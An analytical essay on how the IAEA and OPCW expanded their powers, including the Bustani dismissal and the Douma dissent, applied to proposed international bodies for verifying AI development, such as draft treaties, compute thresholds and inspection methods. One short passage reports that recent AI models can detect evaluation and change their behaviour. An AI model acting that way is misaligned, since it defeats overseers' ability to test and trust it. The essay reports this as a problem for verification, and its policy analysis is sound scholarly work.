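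If this theory is right, an agency would gain a new power only when enough governments support it to win a vote. If the members later disagree, officials would continue under their last valid instructions because no side has enough votes to change them. An agency that defies a powerful government may therefore still be following its members' collective instructions.

Barnett and Finnemore argue in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999) that the officials of these organizations have authority of their own, partly because people accept decisions that follow impersonal rules and partly because officials have expertise and information that governments lack. Others are more willing to defer to officials because they seem to be neutral technicians. Officials can then define a problem in a way that calls for a larger role. International bodies that train a country's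 police, for example, soon find that the police need working courts, the courts need lawyers, and the lawyers need a code of law.

Barnett and Finnemore also object that principal-agent theory has to assume in advance what officials want. A lawyer's aims are easy to assume because the lawyer has a practice before taking on a client, but an international agency gets its mission from the governments that are supposed to control it. The usual guess is that officials want bigger budgets and wider remits, which does not explain why many NATO officials opposed the alliance's enlargement.

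If this second view is right, we should find that proposals for new powers came mainly from the staff, who presented them as technical necessities, and that each new task created a need for another. We should also find that the staff sometimes obtained powers that strong governments did not want them to have.

At the IAEA and the OPCW, the staff and the powerful governments often wanted the same thing, and both explanations fit those cases equally well. Cases in which someone wanted a power and did not get it are more informative.

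### Who proposed, who drafted and who could refuse

Hans Blix was campaigning for stronger safeguards within months of the discoveries in Iraq. In 1991 he told the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the inspection system "should be given sharper teeth". According to Rosenthal and colleagues, he wanted more information, including data on exports; access to suspicious locations; access to the Security Council; a stronger right to inspect unannounced; and easier visas for inspectors. He later stressed, in an interview for the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, that the agency needed to remain impartial and technically credible. Officials draw their power from these qualities, according to Barnett and Finnemore.

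His staff then did most of the early drafting, producing several versions of what became the Additional Protocol between May 1995 and May 1996. They also chose its legal form. Rockwood recalls in the PNNL training material that they decided against amending INFCIRC/153 because reopening it might have led to "back-sliding". Officials thus steered governments away from a negotiation in which the agency could have lost existing powers.

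The Secretariat also had help from outside experts on the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, whose members the Director General appoints. The group's recommendations were the basis for discussion from 1993. Littoz-Monnet (2017) describes how staff at UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, went further and used experts to move into bioethics, where the agency had no expertise. She argues that officials can do this when states are not deadlocked. The IAEA's staff had that advantage after Iraq because most governments agreed that safeguards needed repair.

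The United States pushed for the new powers alongside the secretariat, and Rosenthal and colleagues consider its leadership essential. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency led the effort, American diplomats lobbied in foreign capitals, and the White House stepped in when needed. Germany, which had a large nuclear industry to protect, was slow to agree. According to Oliver Meier, whom Rosenthal and colleagues cite, it took a personal call from President Clinton to Chancellor Kohl to change the German position. The US Department of Energy funded their history, which may give Washington somewhat too much credit, but they also describe Blix's steady engagement and his staff's technical support as necessary.

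Neither the United States nor the Secretariat got everything it asked for. The United States strongly supported a duty to report dual-use equipment, meaning goods with both nuclear and ordinary uses, but the first formal draft, which reached the Board in June 1996, no longer included it. The Secretariat had proposed that states report both imports and exports of nuclear equipment and that the agency verify the reports. A committee of member states negotiated the final text of the Protocol, which required reports only on exports and did not provide for systematic verification. Governments worried about the cost to their industries had the votes to insist on these limits and could still decline to join, so the Secretariat does not appear to have been acting outside member states' control.

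At the OPCW, governments did more of the work themselves, but the Director-General, Ahmet Üzümcü, also took an active part. After his London speech in May 2018, he told an audience in Washington in June that the failure to identify attackers was a "major gap", according to Sanders-Zakre. When the members met, he called investigations essential to preserving the Convention's core norms, credibility and integrity, in a statement that Orakhelashvili quotes. He was presenting a disputed political choice as something the rules themselves require, which is much what Barnett and Finnemore would expect of an official.

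His support probably helped the sponsors, but he did not give them the idea, since the Security Council had already assigned the same task to the Joint Investigative Mechanism in 2015.

| Expansion | Who started it | Who wrote the text | Who paid | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuller use of existing safeguards agreements, 1991–95 | Blix and the Secretariat | Secretariat, with changes requested by Board members | IAEA members, through the budget | A majority of the Board |
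| Additional Protocol, 1997 | Blix, with strong American support | Secretariat, then a committee of member states | IAEA members, through the budget | A majority of the Board; any state, for itself, by not joining |
| State-level concept, from 2002 | Secretariat | Secretariat | IAEA members, through the budget | A majority of the Board |
| Attribution in Syria, 2018 | French-led coalition, after vetoes in the Security Council | Britain | OPCW members, plus voluntary contributions | Just over a third of the votes cast in 2018; two-thirds now |

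Governments negotiated the Additional Protocol line by line, and each decides whether to be bound by it, so it was not mission creep. The attribution decision was not mission creep either when OPCW members adopted it, but they now have weaker control over the mandate because ending it requires a two-thirds majority. The Synergia Foundation's *OPCW* reports that India's ambassador, Venu Rajamony, warned that the decision would give the Director-General "unprecedented and unchecked powers". The powers were new, but "unchecked" goes too far because the members vote on the budget and receive regular reports.

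The state-level concept comes closest to mission creep, because the Board only ever took note of it. A simple majority could have stopped it at any meeting, but none formed. Officials can achieve a lot with proposals that the most influential member states are likely to support and the others are unlikely to fight.

On balance, principal-agent theory fits the record better than Barnett and Finnemore's account. Their account explains well where many of the ideas came from and how staff filled gaps in their instructions, but coalitions of governments determined which major new powers the agencies obtained.

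### What parliaments approved

Governments can control an agency without their parliaments or voters having much say. The Additional Protocol came closest to democratic consent. The Board approved the model text in May 1997, but member states still had to adopt it, as the title of the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Approves '93+2' Protocol; Awaits Adoption by Member-States* indicates. Rosenthal and colleagues report that governments realized early that some measures went beyond their national laws. Reports on private companies and access to private property raised questions about individual rights, so many countries had to review their legislation or constitution. Even so, a parliamentary vote was not guaranteed everywhere, because a government whose own law allowed it could bring the Protocol into force by signature alone.

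The measures of 1992 and 1995 had no such stage. Diplomats from the 35 states on the Board dealt with them in Vienna. Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT, describes a "general acceptance" that existing agreements already covered unannounced visits and environmental sampling during inspections, such as wiping surfaces for uranium particles. Governments accepted this, but a parliament that had approved a safeguards agreement in the 1970s had probably never heard of that kind of sampling.

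The OPCW's supporters can point out that national authorities had ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, including the article that lets a two-thirds majority decide matters of substance. But consenting to a voting procedure is weaker than consenting to a particular new task. Most parliaments had no realistic chance to debate the new task in the two weeks between Britain's first draft and the vote. Once the mandate existed, they could still question ministers or object to paying.

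A vote among states is also a poor measure of what people want, because each state has one vote whatever its population. China and India, which together have more than a third of the world's population, both voted against the decision. If the Convention permitted the task, the majority was lawful under the voting rule, but it cannot show that most of humanity supported the decision.

### Lighter obligations for the strongest states

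The NPT does not require the five countries that had nuclear weapons before the treaty (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) to accept safeguards, though each has made a voluntary agreement with the IAEA. In the negotiations over the Additional Protocol, these governments tended to favour the most stringent measures, although China did so less consistently. Rosenthal and colleagues note that concerns about applying the measures at home did not directly affect these governments. Most of the burden would fall on countries such as Germany, which had large civilian nuclear industries but no nuclear weapons.

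In return, the non-nuclear states got the nuclear-weapon states to accept parts of the Protocol. It could not have passed otherwise, according to Rosenthal and colleagues. The United States accepted all the measures but kept the right to exclude activities of direct national security significance. Russia and China accepted only the measures that concern their dealings with non-nuclear states.

The technical case for the difference is that inspectors look for signs that a state is secretly making a bomb, and there is little point in looking for them in a country that openly has nuclear weapons. This does not answer the complaint about fairness, because reports and visits burden a company commercially whether or not its government has nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the NPT, had agreements covering only particular facilities and did not want the new measures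 applied to them. Many developing countries had little interest in tighter safeguards and feared that paying for them would reduce the technical help they received from the agency.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is more equal on paper, since it bans the same weapons for all its members. They are less equal when they go to the Security Council. Tierney observes that a state with a veto has delegated less authority than the others, because it can block any decision it dislikes. Russia used its veto to end the Joint Investigative Mechanism, but had no veto when the question moved to the Conference, where members have equal votes. The Conference's decision also treated members unequally, because it created a standing investigation of only one country, Syria.

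### American spies among the inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted to verify that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons. Iraq refused to let in American troops, partly because they might spy, and UN inspectors were the compromise. The Security Council gave the nuclear work to the IAEA and created a new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), to handle chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles.

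Tierney shows how independent UNSCOM could be. It could inspect sites that neither Iraq nor the Council had named, and could ask governments for intelligence. Despite US objections, it set up its own unit to analyse that intelligence, and in 1995, despite Russian objections, it created another to uncover what Iraq was concealing. When Russia and France complained in 1998 that the inspectors were too aggressive, UNSCOM's head, Richard Butler, did not change course, because the Council as a whole had not told him to. Any of the five permanent members could block new instructions, so he could continue as long as they disagreed.

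UNSCOM's staffing rules gave it much less protection. Its 100 to 120 staff were outside the UN's normal civil service system. They did not have to reflect a balance of nationalities or sign the usual documents forbidding them to represent their home countries' interests. According to Tierney, credible evidence emerged in 1998 and 1999 that the United States had sent intelligence officers into Iraq with the inspectors, and that these officers had planted listening devices that transmitted to Langley, Virginia, the home of the CIA. Iraq had been making such accusations for eight years. UNSCOM stopped work in January 1999, and the Council replaced it that December with a new commission, UNMOVIC.

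The espionage was only one reason for the change. France, Russia and China also had financial reasons to want sanctions on Iraq lifted, and Iraq was still obstructing the inspectors.

Tierney defends the inspectors, arguing that they effectively pursued their 1991 mandate. After the 2003 invasion, an American-led search with thousands of staff and unrestricted access found no weapons of mass destruction, which suggests that the inspections had worked. Finding what Iraq was hiding was also hard without intelligence from governments. These are good arguments for having inspectors and letting them receive intelligence, but they do not justify letting a member state use an inspection as cover for its own spying, which is as easy when the inspection succeeds as when it fails.

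UNSCOM could ignore the open objections of great powers but had little protection against one of them secretly using it. Its successor, UNMOVIC, did better under great pressure. Before the invasion, the American government wanted UNMOVIC, then led by Blix, and the IAEA to report findings that would help it win a Security Council vote for war. Some senior American officials thought Blix was a liar, but Tierney finds that they could do very little to shape the reports.

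### The removal of José Bustani

The United States had more success at the OPCW. In 2002, the Conference removed the Director-General, Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, before the end of his term. The official reason was a lack of confidence in him. Bustani complained to the International Labour Organization's tribunal, which hears employment disputes from many international organizations. He argued that this reason was extremely vague and that the Conference had bowed to political pressure instead of acting in the organization's interest, according to Migalhas, a Brazilian legal news site that reprints the ruling.

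In *Judgment No. 2232* (2003), the Administrative Tribunal ruled for Bustani and set aside the Conference's decision to dismiss him. Stanič (2004) reports that the tribunal found the dismissal had followed insistent requests from the United States. *The Relevance of Bustani Judgment of the Administrative Tribunal of the ILO* treats the case as an important precedent for the autonomy of international organizations. But the ruling came on 16 July 2003, more than a year after his dismissal, and did not reinstate him.

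The case for the Conference is that members should be able to dismiss the head of their organization when they no longer trust him. *Casenote*, a legal commentary on the ruling, points out that a Director-General is more than an ordinary employee, and that the tribunal took a novel step by overruling the political body in which all the members sit. In principal-agent theory, dismissal is a principal's most basic control. If no majority could ever dismiss a Director-General, Rajamony's fear of unchecked power would be much better founded.

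However, Bustani had a fixed term, which protects a Director-General only if a majority needs a better reason than loss of confidence to end it early. Otherwise, a powerful government that can persuade or pressure enough others has leverage over every report he signs. This episode shows that the agency was too exposed to a powerful state. It also makes India's 2018 warning more serious, because a Director-General with wide discretion over whom to accuse may still depend for his job on a coalition that one government can assemble. An accused state outside that coalition is worse off facing both problems than either one alone.

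### The dissent over Douma

The dispute over Douma began inside the OPCW. In 2019 its Fact-Finding Mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used as a weapon in Douma in April 2018. Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector, had written an engineering assessment of the two gas cylinders found there. He thought they had more probably been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. The final report did not mention his conclusions, and his assessment was leaked. Another inspector, Brendan Whelan, also objected to the OPCW's handling of the investigation. The two men's supporters accuse senior managers of suppressing evidence the team had collected in Syria.

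Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal's ruling proves them* (2026), which is highly critical of the dissenters' supporters, stresses that Henderson wrote only of probabilities and reached no firm conclusion. Activists nevertheless treated his document as proof of a hoax, and one group declared it "beyond reasonable doubt" that rebels had staged the attack.

Two days after the leak, and shortly before Henderson's contract was due to end, the OPCW suspended him and had him escorted from its headquarters. It then investigated possible breaches of confidentiality. The Director-General, Fernando Arias, defended the organization by attacking the two men's conduct, saying they had taken "matters into their own hands" and calling their behaviour egregious. The Ron Paul Institute's *New leaks shatter OPCW’s attacks on Douma whistleblowers*, a partisan article on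 the dissenters' side, quotes these remarks to dispute them.

An inspectorate has good reasons to punish leaks. They may endanger witnesses, and states will not open their laboratories to people who might publish what they see. But according to Whelan (2026), after six years of litigation, the tribunal that had ruled for Bustani ordered the OPCW to reverse its sanction against Whelan and pay him damages. Whelan is not a neutral source, since he won the case, though he acknowledges that his victory was not complete.

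The tribunal was deciding an employment case, so its ruling is not evidence of how the cylinders got to Douma. The OPCW's own investigators later found that the Syrian air force had dropped the chlorine, but that doesn't show that the organization treated its inspectors properly.

The dissenters' supporters believe that Western governments influenced the report. The Ron Paul Institute cites an email in which an unnamed former senior official said they had not spoken out because of outside pressure and possible threats to their family. Readers cannot test an anonymous claim, and it is much weaker evidence than the tribunal's findings about American pressure in the Bustani case. There is better evidence that the OPCW's managers had too much power over their staff. The managers decided which technical judgements reached the member states and later punished an inspector, but a tribunal reversed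 the punishment.

Specialists often disagree about physical evidence, and Henderson may well have been wrong. If the Fact-Finding Mission had published his calculations and its reasons for rejecting them, governments could have judged the disagreement for themselves. Instead they learned of it from a leak, and Assad's defenders could present an ordinary technical dispute as a cover-up.

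## What powers have been proposed for an AI verification body

No international organization inspects AI development. Krawec wrote in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (July 2026) that no international regulatory body for AI existed, and the agreements reached that September did not create one. Six American companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators, the news agency ANI reported in September. The United States and China agreed to a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. The companies admit auditors and evaluators by choice, and the two governments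 have so far agreed to talk but not to admit each other's inspectors.

Researchers have proposed going further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty with commentary. The researchers, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, fear that AI much smarter than humans would kill everyone if developers built it with present methods, so their treaty would stop its development, under the leadership of the United States and China.

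Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) proposes that development of the most advanced AI continue under supervision. Governments would build an International AI Agency in five phases. Like the IAEA, it would spread the benefits of the technology and check that countries use it safely. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, sketches an organization modelled on the OPCW. This proposal came out of a research event that Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre held in April 2026.

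All three designs start from computation. Developers create an AI model through a training run, often lasting months, in which specialized chips adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights. A compute threshold is the amount of computation above which a rule applies to a training run. Computing capacity is usually measured in H100s, which are AI chips made by Nvidia.

| | Scher and colleagues | Belfield | Andersson Sundén and colleagues |
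|---|---|---|---|
| What governments or companies declare | Every cluster above 16 H100s; every training run above 10²² operations | Planned runs at the frontier, large data centres, security measures and test results, at first to national governments | No list; the body collects data on power, chip exports and cloud use |
| Where inspectors may go | Declared data centres at all times; suspected sites within 24 hours | The largest data centres, in the last phase | The most important facilities routinely; others after an alarm or a request |
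| Who can order an inspection of a suspected site | The Executive Council, unanimously | Not specified | An automatic trigger, or a member state by request |
| Who judges a violation | The Executive Council | Not specified | Not specified |
| Who may change thresholds | The secretariat, subject to a veto; its head alone for 30 days | Not specified | Not specified |
| Who may add powers | The Executive Council, unanimously | Not specified | Not specified |

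### Declarations and access

The draft treaty requires any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) to be kept in a declared facility. Governments have 120 days to list these clusters and must update the list every 90 days. Before moving AI chips, they must give the treaty's secretariat, the Coalition Technical Body, 14 days' notice and wait for its approval.

The 16-chip limit is meant to slow cheating. The treaty bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and allows those between 10²² and 10²⁴ only with approval and monitoring. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its rated speed. Sixteen of them would need about a week to reach 10²² and about two years to reach 10²⁴, so an owner who hid the largest permitted cluster would gain little from it. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses that need further study.

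Before a monitored run, the developer must show the secretariat all the training code and data. Inspectors representing the United States and China must then approve the run in writing at the site, and either can refuse. While the chips are working, the treaty requires continuous verification through methods such as inspectors, cameras and measurements of power use. If the secretariat decides that these methods cannot give enough assurance, the owner must switch off the chips. The IAEA has no such power, and when its inspectors lost track of Iran's centrifuge production, it could only report that this had happened.

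For secret sites, the draft allows "less extensive physical access for foreign inspectors" and relies more on automatic monitoring. This is a form of managed access, which protects secrets while still letting inspectors find out what they need to know. Scher and colleagues included it because armies and intelligence agencies would otherwise reject the treaty. But a government that wanted to cheat would have good reason to do so in a building it could label military, as North Korea did with its waste stores in 1992.

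Belfield would begin with national laws requiring companies to notify their own governments of planned training runs above about 10²⁶ operations. That threshold is a hundred times the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training runs. Part of this legal basis has since gone, because a new US executive order in January 2025 revoked the one that required such reports (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

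The agency would first compare companies' promises with their actions, then try out remote monitoring that does not reveal the content of a computation. Its auditors would enter data centres only in the fifth phase. Even then, Belfield suggests, they might only examine randomly chosen chips for signs of tampering with the monitoring. The plan is cautious partly because the American pharmaceutical industry, worried about trade secrets, lobbied in the 1990s against a verification protocol for the treaty banning biological weapons.

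Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose an AI inspectorate that would rely first on remote monitoring and second on visits. They model this on the nuclear test ban organization, whose monitoring system has 337 facilities. They examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and found that inspectors employed by an institution rely on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. They overstate how firmly these data support their call for a new inspectorate, because multilateral treaties used institutional inspectors in less than half of cases (47.4 per cent), though that is about ten times the rate for treaties between two states.

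### Who sends the inspectors and who judges the result

Under the draft treaty, a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a suspected site, "requires approval by consensus of the Executive Council", whose first members are the United States and China. The treaty makes no exception for a member that is itself under suspicion. Scher and colleagues say they modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they reversed its voting rule, which requires a large majority to stop an inspection rather than unanimity to start one.

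China and the United States could therefore each block inspections on their own territory. The inspected country must also approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year unless the Council changes the limit.

The Council also decides by consensus whether a state has broken the treaty. If it finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. Either founding member can veto a finding against itself, so these penalties apply mainly to other states.

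Scher and colleagues rely on two other provisions to make the great powers comply. The first lets the United States and China each run their own verification effort with the secretariat's help. The secretariat "does not filter or withhold information from the U.S. and PRC", and it must give them every declaration and inspection result. In Iraq, the United States had to hide its intelligence officers among the UN's inspectors. Under the proposed treaty, the two governments would receive the inspectors' information openly, while the other members would have no equivalent right to it.

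The second provision permits force. If there is "credible evidence" that anyone is developing or about to develop superintelligence in violation of the treaty, a member may take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware. These are supposed to be a last resort, but the member does not need the Council's permission. The Council reviews the action afterwards, again by consensus, so the United States or China could veto a finding that its own attack was unjustified.

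Scher and colleagues answer that states would act in self-defence regardless of any treaty, and that written conditions make abuse less likely. Under the draft, the attacker must explain its aims publicly and stop once the danger has passed, and the other members are asked not to retaliate. No safeguards agreement imposed such conditions when Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear plants in 2025. A government deciding whether to join would have to weigh this provision at least as carefully as the inspections.

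Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose "automatic compute-anomaly triggers that bypass the state-accusation bottleneck". Unusual computing activity at a site would trigger an inspection without any government having to request one. They observe that states tend not to request challenge inspections when the suspect has a powerful patron, a pattern that fits the OPCW's record.

This would solve a problem, but it would also give great power to whoever sets the trigger. Suppose the network checks 1,000 data centres once a week and raises a false alarm in one check out of 1,000. Inspectors would then make about 52 needless visits a year. If the error rate were one in 100, they would make 520. Ansari found no published study of how often work other than AI training sets off alarms based on electricity use, so nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth for those alarms. Andersson Sundén and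 colleagues leave the calibration of the triggers for later. A technician could increase the number of needless visits tenfold by changing one setting, without a vote by member states.

Under the Secure Chips Agreement, a companion treaty in Belfield's plan for the agency, members would not export large quantities of advanced chips to a country that had failed to comply with the agency's standards. The plan does not say who could order an inspection or which body would decide that a country had failed to comply. The choice of that body matters a great deal, because Belfield thinks the most likely members are the United States and its allies, without China. A finding of non-compliance by such a group could easily look like a disguised trade restriction.

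### Who may change the thresholds and the powers

The draft treaty provides three ways to change the rules. In the fastest, the Director-General, who heads the secretariat, may change the compute thresholds, the size of cluster that governments must declare, and the boundaries of forbidden research "immediately in the case where inaction poses a security risk". The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

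This emergency power is well designed in that it expires by itself, but it would be a large power for one official. During those 30 days, the Director-General could outlaw training runs that had been legal the day before. The Council appoints the Director-General for four years and can recall them only by consensus, so either founding member could keep a Director-General in office after the other had stopped trusting them.

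The wording is less clear for ordinary technical changes. Article III says the secretariat "proposes" changes to definitions and procedures, which suggests that the Council must approve them. Article XIV says the secretariat "may change specific definitions and implementation methods", subject to the Council's veto, and on that reading a change takes effect unless a Council member objects. The dispute over the IAEA's state-level concept also concerned whether silence counts as consent.

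Technical changes could be extensive. The treaty lists some methods for monitoring chips, including devices that would let the Council disable them remotely, but the list is open-ended and the secretariat may update it. The IAEA introduced environmental sampling under a similarly open clause in INFCIRC/153. The secretariat's research division may also redefine which research is restricted. For now the restrictions concern general-purpose AI and the design and manufacture of AI chips. Scher and colleagues expect that the restrictions may need to cover other approaches to AI, and each extension would limit what more scientists may study.

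More fundamental changes require an amendment. Amendments proposed by the Executive Council "become effective upon consensus of the Executive Council." Other members may suggest amendments, but the Council "is not obligated to adopt" them. These members have no vote on the Council's own proposals and no right to stay in the treaty on the old terms. Two governments could therefore give the inspectorate a new power over every other member. By contrast, a state can decline to sign an Additional Protocol with the IAEA, and every OPCW member has a vote.

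A state that wants to leave the agreement must give 12 months' notice. During that time, it must surrender its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment or let others disable them. It may still face Protective Actions after it leaves.

Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement on practical grounds. No AI treaty would work without the United States and China, a small Council can act quickly, and the need for consensus protects the limits from governments that would like to relax them. All of this is true, but if the thresholds became too generous, the consensus rule would also let either country stop the Council from lowering them for more than 30 days. The arrangement also does little to reassure people who fear an unaccountable global authority. The Council would not see its amendments as mission creep, since it would knowingly authorize each one, but they could expand the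 body's powers without anyone else's consent.

Belfield sees it as an advantage that the agency's safeguards and responsibilities "could evolve incrementally over time", as the IAEA's did after its first limited guidelines of the late 1950s. Belfield does not specify who must agree before the agency moves from one phase to the next. Governments might well negotiate and sign a new agreement for each phase, in which case nobody would be deceived, but a country that depended on imported chips would still find it hard to refuse. A state that rejected the later phases could lose its access to advanced AI, whereas rejecting the Additional Protocol means giving up the IAEA's most favourable conclusion.

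Andersson Sundén and colleagues make the strongest case for revising inspection procedures frequently, but they give the least detail on how to do it and do not say who would. They point out that the procedures of the Chemical Weapons Convention have largely stayed the same since 1997 because chemical weapons have hardly changed. AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so AI inspection procedures would need continuous revision.

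### What inspectors could measure

The proposed powers are useful only if inspectors can learn something by using them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, gives inspectors two tasks. They must confirm that declared computing work was what its owner claimed, and establish that there was no undeclared work in either known or hidden data centres. These tasks correspond closely to checking that a nuclear declaration is correct and complete, and Baker and colleagues started from an IAEA framework. They propose six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle accomplish both tasks on its own.

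| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Record traces of what the chip has computed | Unsolved technical problems; suppliers may be untrustworthy |
| Network taps | Copy the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors outside the chip | Estimate total computation from power use and similar signals | Needs separate trusted computers to check the declared work |
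| Whistleblower programmes | Encourage staff to report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Expose contradictions between employees' accounts | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Find hidden sites and activities | Other countries cannot easily check it |

The third layer resembles nuclear bookkeeping. Inspectors would repeat part of the declared work on computers they trust, to see whether it produces the claimed result and how much computation it takes. They would then look for a difference:

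unexplained computation = computation the chips performed − computation needed for the declared work.

A data centre's compute accounts could balance, within the margin of error, even if it had broken the treaty. At their rated speed, 10,000 H100s perform about 7.7 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. If the sensors could be wrong by 5 per cent, as many as 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations might go unnoticed, which is nearly four times the amount at which Scher and colleagues would ban a training run.

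Baker and colleagues also designed the six layers for larger computations than the draft treaty's thresholds, namely work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. Even 2,000 H100s running for two months at rated speed would perform about 10²⁵ operations, ten times the level the treaty would ban and a thousand times the level at which its monitoring starts. They chose this scope partly to keep inspectors away from small computers and private users. Adopting the treaty's lower thresholds would require more precise methods than most of these layers are expected to provide.

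Most of the hardware does not yet exist in a form that inspectors could trust. Baker and colleagues say that a determined government could probably get around the first three of the six layers until engineers make substantial progress. The other three are available sooner because they depend on people, but nobody knows how well they would work.

Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and also found that those a treaty would need most, such as meters inside the chip, are the least developed. Chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop such meters, according to an estimate Ansari cites, and another four years would pass before enough chips had them. Cloud companies' billing records are usable today, but they do not cover computers that a company or government runs for itself.

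In tests across ten types of model, software distinguished AI training from other computing work with 95 per cent accuracy when the operator was not trying to hide the training. Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested these methods against operators who disguise their work.

Krawec approaches the question from the IAEA's side and assesses 24 tools that the agency uses to evaluate countries, asking of each whether AI verification could borrow it. Three of them show the range:

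- Krawec rates a database of public information as highly feasible. The IAEA's version gathers news, scientific papers and company announcements automatically twice a day, and analysts then check the entries. Independent researchers could build one for AI without anyone's permission.
- Voluntary reporting is moderately feasible. AI companies already publish documents about their models' abilities and risks, and they might add incident reports or the results of tests.
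- A compulsory inventory of the hardware in each data centre has low feasibility, because it requires an authority that can demand one.

Chips are at least as easy to count as fuel rods, so the inventory's low rating is due more to a lack of legal authority than to a lack of technology. The tools that a verification body could use immediately are those that need no new powers, and they would reveal only what companies publish or journalists discover.

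### Whether a model can be verified like uranium

Critics of the comparison between nuclear and AI verification object that inspectors can weigh uranium and test its enrichment, but no instrument measures an AI model's capabilities. Andersson Sundén and colleagues accept much of this. They write that a chemical inspector may only need to establish that a substance is present, whereas an AI inspector has to ask "is this capability dangerous?" The same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon.

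Tests of finished models cannot fully verify how the models behave. Unlike a uranium sample, which gives the same reading whether or not an inspector is watching, recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour (Rost, 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*). Rost argues that even full access to a model's weights and training records does not solve this problem.

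The usual proposal is for inspectors to examine the production process instead of the product. Belfield concedes that a trained model is intangible but points out that training it is a physical process. If the trends of 2024 continue, the largest training run in 2030 would use the equivalent of tens of millions of H100 chips and five gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people. It would be hard to hide from satellites and power companies. The supply chain for AI chips is also narrow. Many steps in making them depend on one to three companies, whereas each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear exporters' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

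This reply is good but incomplete, and the objection also exaggerates how much the IAEA depends on weighing material. The agency has also used satellite images, documents and tips to find hidden plants, and much of that approach would work for secret data centres. It is harder to find an AI equivalent of environmental samples, which can expose concealed work long after it took place. The closest would be a tamper-proof record inside the chip, which is among the least mature of the technologies.

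Inspectors can estimate computation by counting chips and electricity, but computation is only a proxy for danger. It becomes a less reliable proxy each year because better methods get more capability from the same computation. Baker and colleagues warn that inspectors could prove that a model stayed under a computation limit without proving that it was safe. Scher and colleagues would prefer to regulate capability directly, but they say nobody can reliably predict it before training.

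Anyone who has the weights of a finished model can copy them. By the middle of 2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations each, and had published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues do not think it is feasible to stop people from using these models, so their proposed treaty limits only further training. They also think it is much harder to verify that an existing model is not doing dangerous work than that nobody is training a new one. They considered this tolerable because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. That judgement is now more than a year old, and they expect monitoring to become harder as models improve.

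Finally, a small group with ordinary computers might discover a method that needs far fewer chips, and power meters would not detect their work. Scher and colleagues therefore extend verification from machines to people. Their treaty would restrict some research, and they suggest that American and Chinese officials interview researchers, that the secretariat keep track of where they are employed, and that auditors be placed inside selected organizations. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to monitor.

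The IAEA had to look beyond nuclear material after 1991. An AI inspectorate that began by counting chips would face similar pressure to widen its inspections once someone did something dangerous with very few chips. It would next turn to inspecting the work of individual scientists.

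## Choosing the rules by which an AI body's powers may grow

Governments writing a charter for an AI verification body could make its rules so rigid that inspectors soon miss the systems they are supposed to find, or so loose that the body gains powers its members cannot take back. Rigid rules would do harm faster in AI than they did with nuclear or chemical weapons, because developers need less computation each year to build an equally capable system.

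### How quickly a compute threshold goes out of date

Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. A threshold meant to keep catching the same systems has to fall just as fast:

threshold after t years = original threshold ÷ 3ᵗ.

It must therefore fall to a tenth of its starting level in about 2.1 years (log 10 ÷ log 3). If the computation needed fell to a sixth each year, the same drop would take about 1.3 years. The draft treaty's size limit for undeclared chip clusters, 16 H100s, would have to shrink at the same rate.

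| Yearly saving in computation | Time until the threshold must be ten times lower | Time until the 16-chip limit must fall to one chip |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.3 years | 4.0 years |
| Threefold | 2.1 years | 2.5 years |
| Sixfold | 1.3 years | 1.5 years |

The true rate is uncertain. The threefold figure is an average of past progress that predates the models of 2025 and 2026, and progress comes in jumps. According to the same 2024 research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of normal progress.

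At the threefold rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ operations today, the most the draft treaty allows, would after about 4.2 years take less than 10²², the level at which monitoring starts. Its developer would then not have to tell anyone about it. Scher and colleagues therefore want both to let the thresholds change and to restrict research on more efficient methods. If progress continued unchecked, they write, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

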